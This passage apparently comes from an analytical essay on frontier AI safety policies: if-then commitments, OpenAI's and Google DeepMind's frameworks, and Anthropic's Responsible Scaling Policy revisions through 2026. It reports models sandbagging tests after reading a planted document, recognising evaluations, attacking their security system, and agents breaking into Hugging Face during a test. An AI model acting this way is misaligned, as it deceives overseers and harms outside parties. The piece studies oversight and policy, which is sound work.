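He sets the threshold by imagining a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep experience in the field. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

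The ideal test would give such people the model and a laboratory and count how many succeed, but nobody can do that safely. Testers could instead have volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute, though even that would be slow and expensive. If the true success rate were 10%, all *n* volunteers would fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 29. So 29 volunteers would all have to fail before testers could be 95% confident that the rate was under 10%. If each attempt took six months, the result would arrive six months after the model did.

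Most companies therefore use much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may or may not be. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the promise takes effect when a model seems close to the threshold, without requiring proof that it has crossed.

The safeguard in this example requires that determined users reliably fail to get the advice and that terrorists be very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Preventing theft is necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

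Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability, and that voluntary commitments won't keep companies from racing toward large profits. He also suggests an escape clause that would let a developer drop its commitment if a rival that had made none was close to building a more capable model. In terms of Carlsmith's stag hunt, a developer under that clause is offering to hold back as long as the others do.

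### From Seoul to the companies' own rules

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France. Each framework would name the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

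The companies at Seoul promised to set risk thresholds, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind then set mostly capability thresholds. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how likely a disaster is after accounting for safeguards, theft and bad luck. But a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk the company is willing to accept once the safeguard is in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it opens a new one. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". Its latest version, 3.1, adds lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks.

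| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | The same, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and misalignment |
| Before public release | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | At a critical level, an internal body accepts the remaining risk after reading a safety case |
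| During development | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | At a critical level, security for the weights that the company judges adequate |
| If a rival is less careful | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival | The company may count the rival's models when it judges how much risk its own would add |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |

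Google DeepMind promises less during development. For weapons and cyberattacks, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. Its security levels are recommendations, which it thinks will work only if the whole industry adopts them. According to Karnofsky, Google's framework in 2024 discussed pausing development if safeguards weren't ready, but also allowed the company to respond with extra protocols.

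Critics make similar complaints about both companies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls version 2 an improvement but says OpenAI hasn't committed to much, because it never specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also sees an improvement over the previous version but objects that Google still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability. Each company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the results itself.

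### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time in August 2026. Its new model, Astra, was doing so well on hacking tests that the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

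Acting on "cannot rule out" is the kind of buffer Karnofsky recommended. It is less clear what the promise required next. In its 2025 text, OpenAI committed in this case to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but Astra did so before the update.

OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security rules, and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began monitoring far more of its training, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the training being monitored. It restarted the large run on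 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.

On a literal reading of "halt", OpenAI broke its promise. The company could answer that it specified the safeguards as it went along and stopped whatever failed to meet them. Either way, the commitment had some effect, since OpenAI accepted delays and a large computing bill that a company with no such policy might have avoided. But OpenAI wrote the Critical standard, applied it and decided that it had passed, all in under four weeks.

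### Finding a dangerous ability in time

If-then commitments assume that developers can measure a dangerous ability before it does any harm. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 challenges this assumption, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability, so the measurement itself caused the harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model involved because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. A company that bases its precautions on its estimate of a model's ability will take too few whenever that estimate is too low.

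The tests of Astra worked better. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that it had seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and exploited two other flaws that nobody had known about. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI had this evidence before release, as the if-then form requires.

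OpenAI released its first model treated as High for hacking in February 2026, and by 7 August it could not rule out the next level, Critical. A company that tests every *T* months and needs *L* months to build the next safeguard must have a warning at least *T* + *L* months before a model crosses the threshold to be ready in every case. If it tests every three months and the safeguard takes nine months to build, it needs a year's warning. OpenAI had about six months between levels, so it would have had to start work on a nine-month safeguard well before the first High model existed.

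Google DeepMind tries to solve this with "alert thresholds", which it sets low enough that a model will cross one if it might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When that happens, the company examines the model and draws up a response. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but a company in a hurry would also want to move it.

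### Models that recognise a test

A test also has to bring out everything the model can do. Researchers call deliberately doing worse on a test than one could "sandbagging". In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research described an experiment in which o3 came across a document indicating that models that did too well at chemistry would not be released, and then gave wrong answers on purpose. The experimenters had planted the document, so this is evidence that a model can sandbag when it has a reason to, but we can't infer much from it about how often models do so unprompted.

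A model has to know that it is being tested before it can sandbag, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. Leike's team at Anthropic reduced this awareness in Opus 4.5 by removing a dataset, but a developer can't count on the cause being a single dataset each time.

OpenAI's results for Astra show how hard this makes it to interpret good behaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, the company gave its models very difficult hacking tasks with an obvious way to cheat, which was to attack the surrounding security system. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Perhaps the new training worked, or Astra may have realised it was being tested, especially since the tests were modelled on a well-known incident. One way to find out is to read the model's written reasoning, but InfoQ's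 *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well people can monitor Astra this way.

Tests of ability are harder for a model to fool than tests of behaviour. Hubinger has argued that developers can draw out a hidden ability by training the model directly on the dangerous task and rewarding success. To keep hiding the ability, the model would have to resist its own training, which is much harder than giving a few wrong answers. OpenAI plans either to use methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

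Running more tests helps less than it seems to. Three independent tests that each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time will all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the tests miss the ability because the model is hiding it, their failures are not independent, and the chance that all three miss it could still be close to 20%.

Google DeepMind has a tracked level for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that they will seriously undermine human control. A model with these abilities might also be able to fail the test for them on purpose, so the threshold is useful only if it is triggered while the model is still bad at deception.

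### Choosing the safeguard in advance

Developers at least know what kinds of safeguard to use against an AI weapons adviser: train the model to refuse, watch for dangerous requests, and guard the weights. It is less clear how well these safeguards work. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that check requests and stricter rules for suspicious accounts. These would have to stop enough of the remaining attempts to meet Karnofsky's standard that determined users reliably fail.

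For misalignment, nobody yet knows what the safeguard should be at the highest levels. OpenAI left it unspecified in 2025. Google DeepMind says it may wait until a model reaches a given level to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. In late September 2026, after rating Astra Critical, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the framework that would require them.

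Karnofsky expected something like this. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he argues that companies should publish imperfect risk policies early and improve them through use, as they do with products. In his Carnegie paper, he warned that if dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not yet be good enough to contain them. His approach applies the iterative view to the rules themselves and has the same weakness, because a company can revise its policy after a breach like July's but not after a failure that nobody survives.

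### The 2023 dispute over conditional pauses

In a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose argued against pausing AI development, just as the first companies were publishing if-then policies. Much of the argument that autumn was about whether these policies were a better kind of pause or a way to avoid one.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, preferred conditional pauses to unconditional ones. Hubinger agreed, in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. If a pause starts today, someone has to decide when it ends, and the 2023 letter gave only a date, in the hope that shared rules would exist by then. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) ties both the stop and the restart to conditions people can check. Companies may also be willing to commit to one because they don't expect to have to pause soon.

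Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, replied that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) are "risk management done wrong". In other dangerous industries, a company first states how much risk is acceptable, as a probability and a severity, then has to show that it stays below that level. RSPs skipped this step, and Campos thought their name made continued scaling sound responsible before anyone had shown that it was. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleagues went further, saying the policies mislead the public about how dangerous the situation is.

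Astra's release supports Campos's objection. The release depended on whether Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI has never attached a number to that phrase, so an outsider can't tell whether the company accepted one chance in a thousand or one in a million. Leahy's complaint is harder to judge because it depends on how the public interprets the policies. OpenAI has at least disclosed Astra's rating and some of the remaining risks.

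Karnofsky's position in October 2023 was unusual because he agreed with much of what the critics believed. He wrote that the world was not ready for AI that could transform society, and that he would pause development everywhere if the decision were his. He was less sure that a pause covering only some countries or companies would do more good than harm, so he supported if-then commitments as a compromise with people who didn't share his fears. That support is consistent with his preference for a full pause if the likely alternative to the commitments is no agreement at all. It is harder to reconcile with his views if companies use the commitments to persuade governments that nothing more is needed, since Karnofsky himself insists that governments must eventually regulate companies more strictly than companies regulate themselves.

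A newer objection is that people don't honour these promises when the condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what someone in 2020 would have written down as a reason to stop. The list would surely have included deceptive behaviour and a model that pretends to be aligned. Models have since done both, and development continued. One can reply that these failures turned out milder than people in 2020 would have imagined, and that it is reasonable to revise a threshold after learning more. But developers do most of the revising, and they have a lot to gain from a higher threshold. Anthropic has since removed its pledge to pause.

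### Where the threshold has to be

If-then commitments suit the iterative view because developers keep building and learning, and stop only when a model becomes more dangerous than their safeguards can handle. In the worked example with eleven generations, a threshold at the eighth would give developers seven rounds of practice before the first compulsory stop. From then on, they would have a reason to finish each repair before continuing.

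Someone who thinks alignment must work the first time can also accept an if-then commitment if the threshold lies safely below the first critical try. The company would then stop at the eighth or ninth generation and never run the eleventh by accident. On this view, a threshold at the dangerous ability would be useless, because the test that detected the ability would also be the critical try. The treaty proposal in *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* has faced a version of this objection, which is that it means racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there.

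Nobody knows where the brink is, and the companies' thresholds for AI research show how easily a developer could pass it. OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level of self-improvement. One is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, which might give some warning. The other is progress at five times the 2024 speed, with each generation taking perhaps four weeks, sustained for several months. After three months at that speed, the developer would have built about three more generations, and the critical try could easily be among them. Google DeepMind has a similar level, which a model reaches once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially.

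The two camps would also disagree about what should end the stop. OpenAI lists several kinds of argument that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One is that the model has shown very few signs of deception or scheming, which is good evidence if behaviour in tests carries over to real use. On the first-try view, though, a successful deceiver would also show few signs. Another is that the model can't cause the harm alone, or has no access to the systems it would need. Arguments of this second kind don't require anyone to trust the model, so both camps can accept them for weak systems. They become less convincing as models improve, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already escaped a system meant to contain them.

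Someone who believes alignment must work the first time would therefore want a low threshold, followed by a stop that lasts until there is a theory good enough to rely on without a trial. MIRI proposes a similar halt, but this one would begin later and let developers learn from weaker models until then. MIRI would object that developers may notice too late that a model has crossed a capability threshold. But MIRI's own limit on training compute is also a kind of if-then rule, and training compute is only a rough measure of danger.

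A threshold that is too low delays developers and deprives them of some useful models, but they can raise it later. If it is too high, they may run the critical system while they believe they are still practising. Even someone who thinks the first-try view is probably wrong therefore has reason to prefer a low threshold, as long as rivals accept it too. If the commitment has an escape clause, one developer who refuses can release all the others from it.

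## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Every version is public, so anyone can compare what the company promised to do once its models became dangerous with what it did as they approached that point. On the iterative view, a developer should improve its rules through use. But some of those rules have to hold even when following them becomes burdensome, because a developer that never pauses to fix problems will carry them into its next model.

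### Safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic organised the 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 applied to the models it had at the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and it required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

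In its original policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a model but could not yet meet the safety rules for that model's level (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). It also promised to work out the tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. The plan was close to a timetable for the iterative view, since Anthropic would prepare for the next level while working at the current one and wait if the safeguards weren't ready.

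Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that each time a model crossed a threshold, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments to act. It already doubted that it could meet the requirements of the highest safety levels alone, and expected governments to be helping by the time it had to.

The 2023 text allowed one exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI).

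### The changes of 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy and reported a few small lapses in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one field, the tests weren't designed to show that the current model was a sixfold increase in scale away from a dangerous one, as the policy required.

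Version 2.0, in October 2024, relaxed several of these rules. Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of tests to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. It dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could measure such margins reliably. Both changes were sensible responses to experience, but a company that tests every six months instead of every three needs three more months of warning to have its safeguards ready in time. Anthropic partly offset this by also requiring new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold.

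In 2024, Anthropic also changed what would trigger the safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter rules. Under the revised policy, it would trigger only further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this ability did not by itself call for ASL-3. The company added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

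It also widened the exception, so that Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

ASL-3 came into force in May 2025. To meet the standard, Anthropic built classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It has kept and improved these protections since. Anthropic has often been unable to tell whether a model has definitely crossed a threshold, and has applied the safeguards anyway. ASL-3 is the best evidence in the policy's history that an if-then commitment can work, because Anthropic named a danger in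 advance, prepared a safeguard for it, and used that safeguard without waiting for proof.

Just before that, however, Anthropic made two changes that weakened the policy. In March 2025, it dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to extract a model's dangerous knowledge by tricking it than by stealing it, and that few employees could carry out a theft. Both arguments are plausible, but the first change let Anthropic reach ASL-3 without defining its next stopping point, and the second relaxed the ASL-3 standard in the same month it took effect.

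### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the next threshold, AI R&D-4, which the company defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned aims and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling it out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

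Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version has no AI R&D-4 threshold. It keeps only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic also removed the pledge to pause in version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

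Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a policy that separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that users and thieves won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
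| Helping expert teams make new weapons, potentially far worse than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and propose ways to detect and respond to an attack | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security strong enough to stop most state-backed theft |
| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive work | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
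| AI that automates research or speeds it up dramatically | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review | A strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious employees and models with dangerous aims |

Anthropic promises to describe the risk of sabotage, the danger closest to the alignment problem, but does not guarantee that it will keep that risk low. It expects to meet its own recommendation, but warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

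Two new kinds of document are meant to maintain the pressure the pledge used to provide. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". One goal was to find more ways around its weapons classifiers than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal with an automated system in October 2026, almost three months early.

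The other is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals are creating similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide.

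Version 3.0 required outside review only if a Risk Report covered a "highly capable" model and had significant redactions. A heavily redacted report on a model just below that level needed no reviewer. Anthropic partly closed this gap in April 2026 by letting the trust request a review of any Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix on competitors contains the only remaining promises to delay, and they apply only to highly capable models.

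If Anthropic has such a model or is about to build one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. In that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

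These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. Because of the wording about evidence, Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it can't find out how careful its competitors are.

In April, the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. This makes clear that the policy allows a pause but doesn't require one.

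Much therefore depends on what "highly capable" means. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December. A model now counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration is likely.

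Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it may sound, and doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve it. If each year developers normally use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate means two years' growth in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

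Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress without AI fell to half its old rate and AI doubled it, total progress would return to the old rate, and Anthropic argues that it might well stay there. But AI would account for half of all progress towards its own successors, which matters to anyone who fears that such systems could pass hidden aims on to the next generation.

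### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

One of Anthropic's three main reasons for the rewrite is that the thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.

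Governments also did less than Anthropic had hoped. California, New York and the European Union began to require safety frameworks from developers, but US federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for the higher levels may also be impossible for a company working alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that found that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

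These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic says that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In the worked example with eleven generations, a careful developer that delays alone can also raise the total risk, but only if the delay helps a careless rival enough.

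The argument therefore supports judging each pause on its merits, though its critics sometimes do not concede even that. It does not justify abandoning the pledge. It also assumes that lessons from weaker models apply to more powerful ones, so that Anthropic's care would make its most powerful system safer than a rival's.

### Two criticisms of the rewrite

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its promises, but should not have let people rely on them. In 2023, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger, who works there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz argues that this impression helped Anthropic recruit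 people who worried about AI, and that Anthropic has now made other companies' promises harder to believe.

Some of the evidence is less damning. Hubinger says he claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, agrees that he and his colleagues made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and calls this poor judgement. But he considers version 3.0 a better policy, because rigid thresholds written years in advance led people to work on the wrong things. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wants the company held to account for promising it.

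Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they viewed it more favourably after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception that applied when rivals were careless. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Dropping the pledge openly and publishing more about the risks seemed better to them than either. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold with expensive requirements.

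They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses most of its redactions. They say it could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. If the problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, they think Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the Risk Reports.

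Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could stop development. The loss of that trigger is harder to make up for with better reporting. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A Risk Report can accurately describe each increase in danger without giving anyone a reason to stop.

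### METR's review of the misalignment case

Anthropic had practised for these reports with a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers its models as of 15 July, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. The most capable models it assessed were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model it calls Model 2.

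Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at doing serious harm covertly. It also considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour without anyone noticing, partly because of its experience with earlier Anthropic models. This reasoning directly assumes that lessons from earlier models transfer to newer ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument is limited because models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

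METR examined this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from the internal version of the report and describes its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says the company's comments did not change its conclusions.

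Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

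This gives the iterative view limited support. The reviewers accepted the conclusion because a model that can't do much harm unnoticed is safe enough whatever its aims are. That reason will stop applying as models improve. To trust a more capable model, people need evidence about its aims, or about safeguards that would hold if its aims were bad, and METR found that part of Anthropic's case weak. But outsiders could find this weakness only because Anthropic published more than its conclusion.

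METR had already criticised an earlier report in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Outside criticism like this can improve a company's reasoning in its next report, if there is time for one.

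### A threshold crossed in advance

In August, Anthropic estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

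Five days later, in a document for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

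Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for measurements. As Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that at least once before, it noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the company hasn't published which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

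Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke its exception for careless rivals if it crossed the equivalent threshold without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.4, it has to carry out the security, monitoring and testing plans in the last row of the table above. Making a strong argument for safety remains a recommendation unless one of the appendix's conditions applies. Anthropic arguably now meets half of the condition about being in the lead, since it expects a highly capable model. To meet the other half, it would need clear evidence that no competitor was close.

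On 30 November, Anthropic nonetheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

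A pause in general release protects the public from misuse of the new models. It does less about misalignment, because a company can keep training a model and using it for research without selling it, and sabotage inside an AI company is one of the main dangers Anthropic assesses in its own reports. Still, the pause shows that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety when no rule forces it to. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but in early December the pause was only days old.

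### Learning from experience or giving way

The iterative view recommends revising a policy after experience, so eight revisions in three years prove nothing by themselves. What Anthropic had learned before each one matters more. Three of the changes look like learning. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after finding that rushed tests were worse, and in May 2026 it redefined its threshold for new biological weapons to fit the danger more closely. It also made the policy stricter by giving its trust more power over outside reviews.

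By the time Anthropic removed the pledge, it had found that safeguards were harder to build and thresholds harder to recognise than it had expected, and that neither governments nor rivals were doing what it had hoped. It had not found that highly capable models would be safer than it had thought in 2023, or that a pause would give it less time to fix them. The trouble with thresholds was a good reason to redesign the tests. The other findings made the pledge harder to keep, but a pledge to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when doing so is hard.

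Anthropic could reply that the pledge had been conditional at least since 2024, when it widened the exception, but it gave up the pledge before it needed that exception. The exception applied only if a rival was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful developers moved ahead, had "not yet arisen".

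The timing of the other changes also counts against Anthropic, because it repeatedly relaxed requirements it was about to face. Two months before ASL-3 took effect, it dropped its duty to define the ASL-4 tests. It also removed the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after admitting that this threshold had become hard to rule out. Still, each change had a defensible reason, and when Anthropic issued version 3.0, it did not weaken the safeguards it was already using.

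The record therefore supports the iterative view as an account of how Anthropic builds and improves safeguards, but it is evidence against relying on the policy as a promise to stop. Whether Anthropic stops depends on the judgement of the people in charge. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. That may be good enough while failures are recoverable, because a bad decision can be noticed and reversed. If alignment must work the first time, the stop has to hold on the one occasion when the company has most to gain by going ahead, and nothing in the current policy would prevent Anthropic from rewriting it that week.

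## Voluntary promises and binding rules

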